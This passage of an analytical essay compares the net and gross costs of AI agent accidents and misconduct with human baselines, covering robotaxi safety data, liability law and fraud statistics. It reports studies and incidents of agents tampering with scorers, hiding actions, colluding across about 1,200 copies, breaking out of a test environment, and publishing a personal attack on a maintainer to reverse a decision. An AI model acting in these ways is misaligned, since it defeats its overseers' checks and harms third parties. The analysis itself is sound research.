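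Human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo (3.77 versus 0.67 per million miles), so Waymo would meet the lower standard if people judged safety by injury crashes. It would have needed about 10 injury crashes over its 271 million miles, instead of 180, to be a hundred times better than human drivers.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) attributes these demands to two biases, which it studied with 4,566 participants. People distrust algorithms, and most drivers believe they are better than average. Drivers who believe this think a car only slightly better than the average driver would drive worse than they do.

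Some drivers would be sensible to refuse a car that is 10% safer than average. By the earlier estimate, sober people in newer cars with driver assistance would have had roughly 290 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, compared with about 920 for such a car and 1,020 for all drivers. The same car could still reduce deaths if it replaced drunk drivers, so a regulator who looks at total harm and a buyer who looks at their own risk can reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

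These studies are weak guides to what people will accept in practice, because few participants had probably ridden in a driverless car when they were surveyed. The studies also cover only driving, and there seems to be no similar survey of how much more accurate the public wants an AI agent to be than a clerk or an accountant.

### The case against offsetting

Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's statistics, and Widen, a law professor, agree that driverless cars should do less total harm than human drivers, but argue that this isn't enough. In one of their hypothetical examples, road deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would call that a success, despite the lower total.

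#### The people hurt may not be the people spared

An agent can lower the average risk while raising the risk for one group. Suppose 5,000 of the invoice agent's 6,000 errors affect a single supplier, which sends 10,000 invoices a year in a layout the agent misreads. The error rate on that supplier's invoices rises from 1% under the clerks to 50%, while the rate for everyone else falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The supplier has good reason to be angry, even though the company's net accident cost is still −$0.8 million.

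The German commission argued that because nobody knows before an accident who the victim will be, a measure that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of the people it later injures. It compared such a measure to vaccination. The commission was discussing programming cars to minimise the number of victims, but the argument also applies to licensing the cars. It does not apply to the supplier, whose risk went up, so offsetting is less fair in this case.

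The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another once the people in danger are identifiable. Under this rule, a car must not swerve into a bystander to save its passengers. The commission couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them.

Waymo does well on this test by its own figures, which show that injury crashes have fallen for pedestrians and cyclists too. Children near school buses could be an exception, if Koopman is right that the cars handle stopped buses much worse than human drivers do. A company would discover such an exception only by publishing separate rates for the groups most likely to be worse off.

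#### Victims have a claim whatever the average

Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Likewise, a surgeon with an outstanding record still has to answer for operating on the wrong knee.

This is a strong argument against using the net figure to reject a victim's claim, but not against using the agent, because a company can deploy the safer system and still pay everyone it injures. At the invented figure of $200,000 per injury crash used earlier, those payments would add about $1.10 to the price of a Waymo ride. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault schemes that would pay victims of AI agents quickly, without anyone having to prove who was to blame. But money can't make up for every injury, and no company could fully pay for a catastrophe that cost more than it owned.

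#### A good average can hide a cheap fix

A company whose agent beats the human baseline may stop looking for accidents it could easily prevent. Koopman and Widen give the example of a car with automatic emergency braking and a computer driver. If the braking cuts crashes by 20% and the computer driver then raises them by 12.5%, the car has 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars (0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9). Its maker can truthfully advertise an improvement, even though the braking alone would have cut crashes by 20%.

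The net calculation in this example is correct, but it compares the car with the wrong alternative. Applying Calabresi's sum would reveal this, because it involves comparing all the available options, including the brakes alone. The objection is to treating the human baseline as good enough.

### Does an agent harm someone if a person would have made the same mistake?

Offsetting looks natural on what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if, and only if, they would have been better off had it not happened. To test this, we imagine the world most like ours in which the event doesn't happen. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held account, though he rejects it.

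Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $81,240 with a smudged first digit. The agent reads it as $61,240 and underpays by $20,000. The clerk it replaced would have misread the digit too. Did the agent harm the supplier?

Under the counterfactual account, whether there was harm depends on which event we remove. In net accounting, we remove the company's decision to use the agent. The clerk then processes the invoice and the supplier is still short by $20,000, so the decision did no harm in this case. In gross accounting, we remove only the agent's misreading. The agent then presumably reads the digit correctly and the supplier gets the full amount, so the misreading did harm. The counterfactual account is compatible with both methods, so citing it rarely settles an argument between them.

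The Santa Monica collision has the same structure. If Waymo's model is right, and a human driver would otherwise have been in the same place at the same speed, using the Waymo left the girl better off. The collision still harmed her, because without it she would have walked to school uninjured.

Cases like these are also unusual. By the earlier estimate, a clerk would have made only about 60 of the agent's 6,000 errors. So even if the act we judge is the decision to use the agent, nearly all the errors harmed suppliers who would otherwise have been paid correctly. A good average therefore doesn't show that the individual victims were unharmed, even on the account of harm most favorable to offsetting.

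#### Pre-empted causes

The standard objection to the counterfactual account of harm involves a backup cause that would have produced the same injury. A robotaxi runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. If it had stopped, a speeding driver in the next lane would have broken the same leg a second later. The pedestrian would have been no better off, so on this account the robotaxi did not harm her. The speeding driver never touched her, so the account apparently implies that nobody harmed her, even though her leg is broken.

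Philosophers have offered several replies:

- **Accept the result.** The robotaxi's developer may have done wrong by letting it run red lights, even if this particular crash left the pedestrian no worse off. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, from 2012, defends the account against five objections, though a defender still has to explain why the pedestrian can claim for her leg. Some philosophers go further and would drop the idea of harm from moral theory.
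- **Count the causes together.** She would have been fine if neither vehicle had been driving dangerously, so the two harmed her jointly. This explains the broken leg, but it gives a share of the harm to a driver who didn't hit anyone.
- **Restrict the alternatives.** Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the account goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion, and that only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. Much then depends on how we choose those alternatives, a difficulty familiar from choosing a human baseline.
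- **Look at causes instead.** *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of the view that an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off, measured against how they were before. The robotaxi caused the broken leg, so it did the harm. But an agent that forgets to pay a supplier leaves the supplier's bank balance as it was, and this view has trouble explaining why that is harmful.

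I find the causal reply the most convincing for crashes and the counterfactual account more convincing for missed payments. A company can use a net figure to choose between clerks and an agent without resolving the dispute, because the figure compares total harm regardless of who harmed whom. The dispute matters more when a company tells a victim that a person would have made the same mistake, which can be true without being a good excuse, as the pedestrian's case shows.

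### What courts compare an agent with

Courts mostly don't offset the harm a defendant does against the harm they prevent. Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, which usually means the care that a "reasonably prudent person" would have taken, as the legal analysis site Lawfare explains. Courts apply that standard to the defendant's conduct in the situation that led to the injury, so a driver who runs a red light can't win by showing that they had fewer crashes than average. The driver may even be automatically negligent for breaking a traffic law.

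A product liability case depends on whether the product was defective, for example because of its design or missing warnings. US courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. This test compares a driverless car with a better driverless car rather than with a human driver. If the company ignored a cheap fix, that would be strong evidence against it, however many crashes its cars had avoided.

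Existing liability law fits AI agents badly. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), US courts often refuse to treat software as a product, which leaves victims to claim negligence. They may struggle to show that a company could have foreseen what its agent would do. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, but that rule doesn't easily extend to AI agents because they aren't legal persons.

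Replacing employees with agents could reduce accidents but leave victims with larger unpaid losses. Suppose employees' careless mistakes cost outsiders $2.0 million a year, all of which their employer must pay. Agents would cost outsiders only $1.2 million, but victims can prove that the company was careless in cases worth a quarter of that. If the company pays only in those cases, victims bear the other $0.9 million.

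| | Employees | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to outsiders | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Paid by the company | $2.0 million | $0.3 million |
| Left with the victims | None | $0.9 million |

The net accident cost is −$0.8 million, but the victims as a group are $0.9 million worse off. The quarter is invented, but the same problem arises whenever an injury happens despite reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework when such care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

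### Proposals for judging AI

One proposal would make offsetting part of negligence law. Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that courts should consider an AI system negligent if it causes injuries more often than the average rate for all people and AI systems doing the same task. The standard would become stricter as safer systems spread, as the table shows using Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate of 3.77.

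| Share of driving done by cars as safe as Waymo's | Highest rate that isn't negligent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.77 |
| 50% | 2.22 |
| 90% | 0.98 |

A rival with 2.0 injury crashes per million miles would be negligent only once Waymo-like cars did about 57% of the driving. This gives companies a good reason not to release a system more dangerous than what it replaces. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also points out that a court could apply the test without working out why the AI did what it did.

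The proposal's weakness is how it treats individual victims. If it were applied literally, nobody hit by a Waymo could win a negligence claim over its software, even if the car had run a red light, because Waymo's average is so far below the limit. Waymo would also save nothing on negligence claims by making its cars even safer.

Koopman and Widen would instead hold the computer driver to the standard a human driver must meet in each case, and make the manufacturer responsible. This seems better for driving, where courts have a century of practice in judging people. It protects victims and still lets regulators use the average when they decide whether to license the cars. The standard is harder to apply to an agent that searches a million files in a minute, because courts can't compare it with a reasonable person doing the same job.

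For such work, *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that does not compare the agent with a human. A court would check whether the developer had built in particular safeguards, such as checking the user's limits before acting, asking for confirmation, and keeping logs that show where the agent departed from its instructions. An agent that paid for a major sponsorship without asking would fail, even if its average record was good. The risk is that developers add a confirmation box to every action and users learn to click it without reading.

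#### New rules and cases

Lawmakers are mostly moving away from offsetting. A directive adopted in 2024 gives EU countries until 9 December 2026 to bring software within their product liability laws. In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would similarly expose developers to claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

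Courts have still made few rulings on agents. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. If courts applied the same reasoning to agents, a company couldn't escape liability for a wrong payment by telling customers to check its agent's work.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but existing law may not give victims anyone to sue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law requires proving intent, which is hard when an agent acts on its own. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that if an agent did something a person could be prosecuted for, possibly nobody would be liable.

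Two proposals from October 2026 would close the gap in different ways. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It also covers the companies and people who operate agents, and includes criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers it covers would have to pay for the harm their agents did, with no deduction for the mistakes that people would have made.

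## Is there a human baseline for deliberate harm by an agent?

Workers steal, cheat and sabotage, so replacing them with agents removes some deliberate harm as well as some accidents. A company can therefore net small-scale misalignment in the same way:

Net cost of misconduct = cost of the agents' misconduct − cost of misconduct by the workers they replaced

Deliberate harm is hard to measure in both people and agents. The existing results are also hard to compare, because the best-known figures for people cover fraud, while most tests of agents check for shortcuts and rule-breaking. Few studies have given people and agents the same test.

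### What employee fraud costs

The most prominent estimate comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners think organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. ACFE applies that rate to the world's economic output in 2024 and gets more than $5.5 trillion.

The 5% is the opinion of people who see far more fraud than most of us do, and such opinions vary by job. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies 2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025), outsiders such as consultants and auditors put the typical loss at 4% of revenue, employees at 3%, and board and audit committee members at 2%. Known losses were just over 1%. Undetected fraud could explain the gap, or people may overestimate losses.

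ACFE's figures for individual cases are firmer but unrepresentative. It asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000. Asking for the largest case pushes both figures up. The survey also didn't count employees who stole nothing, so it can't show how likely a clerk is to commit fraud in a given year.

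Suppose the invoice company employed 100 clerks, and one clerk in a thousand committed a fraud each year. At $50,000 per fraud, the median for ordinary employees in ACFE's cases, the company would expect to lose $5,000 a year. At the average for all of ACFE's cases, it would expect to lose $145,700. Expected cost should be calculated from an average rather than a median, but this average includes frauds by owners and executives, whom the agent doesn't replace and whose frauds caused a median loss of $475,000. So even if we knew how often clerks steal, the amount to subtract could be anything from half a cent to 15 cents an invoice.

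ACFE counts only misconduct for personal enrichment. That excludes a technician who wipes a server out of spite. It probably also excludes a clerk who marks a pile of invoices as checked without reading them. The clerk is the closest human equivalent to most of the cheating that researchers have found in agents, so the fraud figures are a poor baseline for this kind of cheating.

### When people and machines get the same dishonest order

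A direct comparison must give people and AI models the same opportunity to gain by cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a game in which players report die rolls and earn one cent for each point they report, so they can earn more by lying. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent to report the rolls for them. The researchers gave those instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, who earned money for following them.

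They then repeated the comparison with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35% of the amount they declared would go to the Red Cross.

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders to cheat fully that agents obeyed | about 25% to 40% | about 60% (tax), 95% (die rolls) |

In the die-roll game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the orders to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Warnings made the models obey less often, and the most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. A company using this method would have to write a separate ban for every kind of cheating it could foresee.

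By the definitions used here, this is misuse rather than misalignment, because the dishonest idea came from the person giving the order. It still matters to a company that replaces its clerks with obedient agents, because a manager who wants to pay fake invoices no longer has to find a clerk who will go along with it. Most people in these experiments refused dishonest orders, even though refusing cost them money.

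Managers might also ask machines to cheat more often than they ask people. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they could instead set a machine's dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from lies without explicitly asking for them. When participants gave written instructions, they asked humans and machines to cheat about equally often in the die-roll game, and machines slightly more often in the tax game.

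The stakes were tiny and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current agent would do if told to falsify a company's accounts. They also don't measure how often an agent would cheat without being asked. To compare agents with people on that, researchers could hire contractors to work through the scenarios they use to test agents. The contractors would have the same tools, rules and opportunities to cheat, and wouldn't be told which part of the job was the test. The rates in the next part are for AI models only.

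### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

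These rates come from tests that offer a way to cheat. Most office tasks presumably don't, so the rates don't apply to office work in general. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that one workplace task in 200 offers a similar temptation.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Workplace tasks per cheat, if 1 in 200 offers the chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 25,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 4,900 |
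| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2,500 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | about 390 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | about 320 |

The order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, so a company's choice of model could matter more than whether it uses an agent.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic the items are. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. The rates don't measure cost, since fooling a scoring program counts the same as destroying another team's work.

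*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, agents search for hidden text within set limits. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These tasks resemble invoicing even less than Gray Swan's do.

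Sabotage has been harder to find. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and confirmed no case of it. Two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the research. Refusals could also slow the research down, though they are visible.

User reports give some idea of severity outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about agents' behaviour, sorted by a language model. About 79% involved no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and many may describe mistakes rather than deliberate harm. As with ACFE's fraud cases, there is no count of the occasions when nothing went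 wrong.

#### The UK incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cybersecurity test. Some of the agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). These agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

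AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. It had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, which it thinks pushed the agents towards more extreme attempts. According to Cyber Daily, the testers also had not realised that they needed to tell the agents not to deceive people.

Few companies would switch off the filters, but many give staff impossible tasks. Some employees might fake a result, but hardly any would harm strangers to finish the job. When people almost never do something, the human baseline is close to zero, so the net cost of an agent doing it is almost equal to the gross cost.

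Other misconduct has an obvious human equivalent. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a software project. After a human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. Some human programmers have done the same after a rejection, so an estimate of the net harm from agents would subtract the harm people cause this way, if it could be measured.

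### Where the comparison with employees fails

The prospect of losing their jobs must stop many employees from stealing. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed about 70% of the perpetrators, and just under 40% of cases led to a conviction. Those are the largest cases that examiners investigated, so the punishment for small thefts is probably lighter. An agent can't go to prison, but its developer can retrain or replace it. We don't know whether that prospect would discourage an agent from cheating or encourage it to hide the cheating.

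**Motives.** Investigators know the usual human reasons for stealing, and 84% of the fraudsters in ACFE's cases had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. An agent has no debts or expensive habits for investigators to notice. It may cheat because its training rewarded it for passing checks, whether or not it had done the work. Faisal also reports August 2026 research in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. If that is typical, small cheats are a warning of worse behaviour as well as a cost, and a net dollar figure would leave out the warning.

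Employees also report each other's fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed about 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55). A company that replaces most of a department with agents loses many of the people who might have reported fraud.

Agents may be poor substitutes for those colleagues. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

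| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, in the first round | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that was accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour, in the same networks | 2% |

The rows come from different experiments, so the 33% is not a baseline for the 2%. Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

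This is strong evidence that one agent's cheating can spread to others. It doesn't show that people would do better, because the experiments included no human teams. Office workers also copy each other's bad habits. ACFE's data don't provide a human baseline either, because they record colleagues who reported a fraud but not those who saw one and kept quiet.

Employees mostly act alone or in small groups. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person. Agents can collude on a much larger scale. According to Faisal, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program of a cybersecurity test. The agents also broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

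Copies of a model can behave alike without communicating. If one clerk pads an expense claim, there is little reason to suspect the other 99, but if one copy of a model deletes a record to pass a check, any other copy may do the same given the opportunity, as with the shared defects described earlier.

### Are agents easier to control than staff?

The best reply to these worries is that a company can watch, test and correct an agent in ways that no employee would accept. It can record every command the agent issues, and it can test the agent with the same temptation a thousand times before giving it access to money. Clerks would quit if their manager tested them by leaving cash on their desks every morning. The typical fraud in ACFE's cases lasted 12 months before anyone found it, but a company could check an agent's log the same day.

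When a developer corrects a model, every copy improves, whereas an employer can't reduce dishonesty across a whole workforce with one update. The improvement between models can be large. In Gray Swan's results, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, a reduction of more than two thirds.

Simpler corrections, such as telling a model not to cheat, work less reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. But four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, which could do more harm in an office.

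Logs help only if someone interprets them correctly. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a similar set of tasks. The two audits probably covered different models and may have defined cheating differently, but a hundredfold gap suggests that a quick look at the logs can miss a lot of cheating. Tests can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until it ends, as employees do during audits.

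On balance, the reply is convincing for petty misconduct, such as faking a check on an invoice, because a company will see many examples and can measure whether its corrections work. It is less convincing for rare misconduct, because even a thousand clean tests would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with misconduct in up to about one run in 330, and an agent that handles a million invoices has many more chances to misbehave than it had in testing.

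### Was it an error or a choice?

Suppose an agent is told to free up disk space but keep one folder, and it deletes that folder. It may have lost track of the instruction or confused two folders with similar names. Or it may have understood the instruction and deleted the folder anyway because that was the quickest way to finish, which would make the deletion misalignment rather than an accident.

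It can be hard to tell whether an agent caused harm deliberately. In one Gray Swan scenario, described by Faisal, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan counts this as cheating, but a careless employee could have done the same by mistake.

The missing report is some evidence of intent, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the database experiments described earlier, at least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had run out of steps. Suppose that 10 of every 100 such deletions are deliberate, and that agents fail to report 60% of the deliberate ones and 20% of the mistakes. That gives 6 unreported deliberate deletions and 18 unreported mistakes. A missing report would then raise the chance that a deletion was deliberate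 from 10% to 25%, so the deletion would still probably be a mistake.

Active concealment is better evidence that an agent acted deliberately, because running out of steps wouldn't explain an altered log. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases where the agent clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both knowingly went beyond its task and acted to avoid detection.

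With an agent, unlike an employee, investigators can also restore the original situation, change one thing and run it again many times.

| Change in the replay | If the deletion was an error | If it was a deliberate shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Give the folder an unmistakable name | Deletions mostly stop | Little change |
| Make some other way of freeing space just as quick | Little change | Deletions become rarer |
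| Ask a fresh copy whether the folder should be kept | It often gets the answer wrong | It answers correctly |

No single replay is conclusive, because an agent might state the rule correctly when asked and still lose track of it 200 steps into a task, as people do.

Kouremetis's experiment can serve as a replay of this kind. About three quarters of the cheating disappeared when the instructions became explicit and threatened failure. Some of that cheating may not have been deliberate wrongdoing, since a model not told to stay off the internet could reasonably treat searching for an answer as allowed. The 8.5% cheating rate that remained is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

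Replays could also help to explain the July incident. On 23 October 2026 AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, acted as it did. A model in a test might attack a target because it wrongly believes that no real person is involved. If the model attacked just as often in replays where it was told that the target was a real person, that explanation would look unlikely.

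Different ways of counting cases can bias a comparison between agents and people. ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud, so its figures leave out many doubtful human cases. Researchers who test agents have a full record of each run and can label every suspicious one. If they count doubtful cases as cheating, agents will look worse than people even if both behave equally badly.

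If a company can't tell whether some errors were deliberate, it can report its accident cost with and without them. If 50 of the invoice agent's 6,000 errors might have been deliberate and each cost $200, they come to $10,000, less than 1% of the gross accident cost. Whether an error was deliberate should still affect what the company does next. If the agent misread the list of folders to keep, a clearer list may be enough. If it read the list correctly and ignored it, the company should take away its permission to delete anything until the developer has found out why.

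## How does the accounting change the comparison with catastrophic misalignment?

Net accounting makes catastrophic misalignment look worse relative to accidents, because it reduces the accident cost and usually doesn't change the expected cost of a catastrophe. In the invented example below, the expected cost of a catastrophe equals the agents' gross accident cost if its annual probability is 0.12%, but it equals their net accident cost at only 0.02%.

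### The break-even calculation

Suppose agents' accidents cost $120 billion a year, and people doing the same work would have had accidents costing $100 billion. Suppose also that a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, a little less than the world's yearly economic output. The break-even probability is the yearly probability at which the catastrophe's expected cost equals the accident cost:

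Break-even probability = yearly accident cost ÷ cost of the catastrophe

Gross: $120 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.12%, or about 1 in 830

Net: ($120 billion − $100 billion) ÷ $100 trillion = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

If the true probability of catastrophic misalignment is above 0.12%, misalignment is the larger cost by either method, and if it is below 0.02%, accidents are. Between those values, which cost is larger depends on the method.

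Some serious estimates fall in that range. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction over about the next decade, or roughly 0.1% a year. If all of that risk came from misalignment, a $100 trillion catastrophe would have an expected cost of $100 billion a year. That is less than the gross accident cost but five times the net cost. Jones's 1% also includes extinction caused by people misusing AI, so the risk from misalignment alone would be lower.

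A figure of $100 trillion greatly understates the cost of extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $100 trillion corresponds to 10 million deaths. The deaths of all 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. The break-even probability would then be about 1 in 670,000 on gross accounting and 1 in 4 million on net. Hardly anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously puts it that low, so the choice between gross and net accounting rarely changes the ranking. The choice matters more for disasters that kill millions of people but leave most of the world intact.

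### Which input matters most?

| Change to the example | Gross break-even | Net break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Agents' accidents cost 10% more | 0.132% | 0.032% |
| Agents' accidents cost 10% less | 0.108% | 0.008% |
| Human accidents would have cost 10% more | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Human accidents would have cost 10% less | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| The catastrophe costs 10% more | 0.109% | 0.018% |
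| The catastrophe costs ten times as much | 0.012% | 0.002% |

The net figure is a small difference between two large numbers, so small errors in either one change it a lot. A 10% error in the agents' accident cost changes it by 60%, and a 10% error in the human baseline changes it by 50%. Errors of that size are likely. In the driving comparison, removing drunk drivers alone might have cut the human baseline by up to 30%.

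A given percentage change in accident costs therefore affects the comparison most, but people disagree far more about the catastrophe. Its cost could be $10 trillion or $80,000 trillion, and its probability is at least as uncertain. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A 5% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.26% a year, which is above both break-even points in the original example. Spread over a century, it is about 0.05% a year, which falls between them. Better accident records would make the break-even figure more precise, but they would not show whether the actual risk is above or below it.

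### When agents are safer than people

If agents' accidents cost $80 billion instead of $120 billion, the net accident cost is −$20 billion, and the formula gives a meaningless break-even probability of −0.02%. In that case, accidents are no longer a net risk to compare with misalignment, and the $20 billion saved is a benefit to weigh against the risk of misalignment.

If we count only accidents and misalignment, the agents are worth having as long as they add less than 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe. Their other benefits, such as cheaper work, would raise that limit.

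This trade-off makes sense only if the same decision produces both the benefit and the risk. A city that bans driverless taxis would bring back crashes by human drivers, but it would probably have almost no effect on the chance that a much more capable model escapes its developer's control. A government could also stop companies from training more powerful general-purpose models without taking the taxis off the road. Although the injuries that Waymo's cars prevent are a good argument for the cars, they do little to justify taking risks with a different system.

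### Four ways to make the comparison

We can calculate a net cost for misalignment too. Suppose the yearly probability of a misalignment catastrophe is 0.1%, for an expected cost of $100 billion a year. If AI also saves an expected $60 billion a year by making other catastrophes, such as pandemics, less likely, the net expected cost is $40 billion a year.

| | Misalignment gross: $100 billion | Misalignment net: $40 billion |
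|---|---|---|
| **Accidents gross: $120 billion** | Accidents cost 1.2 times as much | Accidents cost 3 times as much |
| **Accidents net: $20 billion** | Misalignment costs 5 times as much | Misalignment costs twice as much |

Mixing gross and net accounting produces the most extreme results. Someone who thinks people worry too much about misalignment can compare the gross cost of accidents with the net cost of misalignment and find that accidents cost three times as much. Someone who thinks people worry too little about it can compare the net cost of accidents with the gross cost of misalignment and find that misalignment costs five times as much. They reach results that differ by a factor of 15 from the same facts.

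The two unmixed comparisons also rank the problems differently, but that isn't a contradiction, because gross and net costs answer different questions.

The comparison can still be consistent when almost nothing is subtracted from the cost of misalignment. Net accident cost excludes only the harm that the replaced workers would have done. The replaced clerks might have committed fraud, but they wouldn't have seized control of a government, so the human baseline for such a catastrophe is close to zero. Under the same rule, misalignment still costs about $100 billion, and it is fair to compare that with $20 billion of net accident costs.

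The $60 billion is a different kind of deduction because it comes from disasters that AI helps prevent, not from workers it replaces. Anyone who deducts it should also deduct the accidents that AI helps prevent. For example, if an agent notices a dangerous drug combination that a doctor overlooked, the prevented injury would reduce the accident total even though the agent replaced nobody.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

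The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extinction, applies this broader kind of netting to extinction itself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, kills everyone against the deaths it might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

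In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *p* as the probability that everyone dies, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so *p* < 97.1%

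The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that risk would be 33.3%, which is still enormous.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk but lets about 2.5% of people die of other causes. It follows from his formula that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to:

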